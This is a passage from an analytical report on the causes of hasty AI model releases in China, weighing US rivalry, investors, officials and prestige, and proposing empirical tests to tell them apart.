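Rivalry with the United States better explains why companies, laboratories and officials all moved at once. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese laboratories "scrambled" to release models after two American shocks, the chip controls and ChatGPT. Kerry Brown of King's College London told Fortune in 2023 that AI had become a proxy for the two countries' battle for primacy. The Shanghai official who warned about losing sight of the leaders' "taillights" was also talking about foreign competition.

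Li denied that Ernie Bot was a tool in that competition, according to Semafor. Baidu's shares also trade in New York, so he had a commercial reason to say this. National rivalry explains less about 2025, when Zhipu was hurrying to match another Chinese company. Chip controls could also make developers less careful, because a developer that is short of chips must choose between training its model and testing it.

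Researchers' prestige mattered at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) even before ChatGPT. In 2021 its developers claimed that their WuDao 2.0 model had set records on nine international tests. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who compared developing large models to "an arms race in AI" and said BAAI had a "duty" to release them. Prestige and national rivalry are hard to separate in that statement.

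BAAI's plagiarised survey of 2022, presumably a response to one led by Stanford researchers, is the clearest Chinese example of haste and carelessness at an organisation without shareholders. But the result was a bad publication, not a dangerous model, and competition between cities does not seem to have played a part.

ChatGPT and rivalry with the United States are the most likely causes of the rush in early 2023. By 2025 the leading start-ups were also hurrying to impress investors and avoid looking weaker than their Chinese rivals. There is less direct evidence for rivalry between officials than for any of these causes, though it may have added to the later pressure through Zhipu's funding.

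### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could measure haste by the days between the end of a model's training and its release, and care by the safety tests its developer completed in that time. The pattern in these measures should differ depending on what caused the haste.

| Cause of haste | When releases should bunch together | Who should test least |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between officials | Shortly before decisions on local leaders' promotion | Developers with city money |
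| Investors | Before funding rounds and share sales | Developers that are running out of cash |
| Rivalry with the United States | After major American releases | All Chinese developers, whatever their owners |
| Researchers' prestige | Before conferences and after rivals' results | Laboratories that compete for top rankings |

Comparing subsidised and unsubsidised developers could mislead, because cities may choose companies that are already fast. Researchers could make a fairer comparison using Beijing's 2025 voucher rules, which set a minimum compute bill of 80 million yuan, by comparing companies just above that minimum with those just below it. Few companies have bills that large, so the test would probably need similar cut-offs from other cities.

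Most city leaders stay in a post for only a few years, so changes of leader would provide more cases. Researchers could check whether a developer slowed down after an ambitious party secretary left. Retirements would be more useful than promotions, because a booming local AI industry may have earned the secretary the promotion.

The filing process complicates all of these tests. A model may be ready for months before the regulator approves it, so the date a developer applies for approval measures haste better than the date of the public launch. If researchers could match the training times in Shanghai's subsidy claims to filing applications, they could see how long subsidised developers in the city spent on their models between training and applying.
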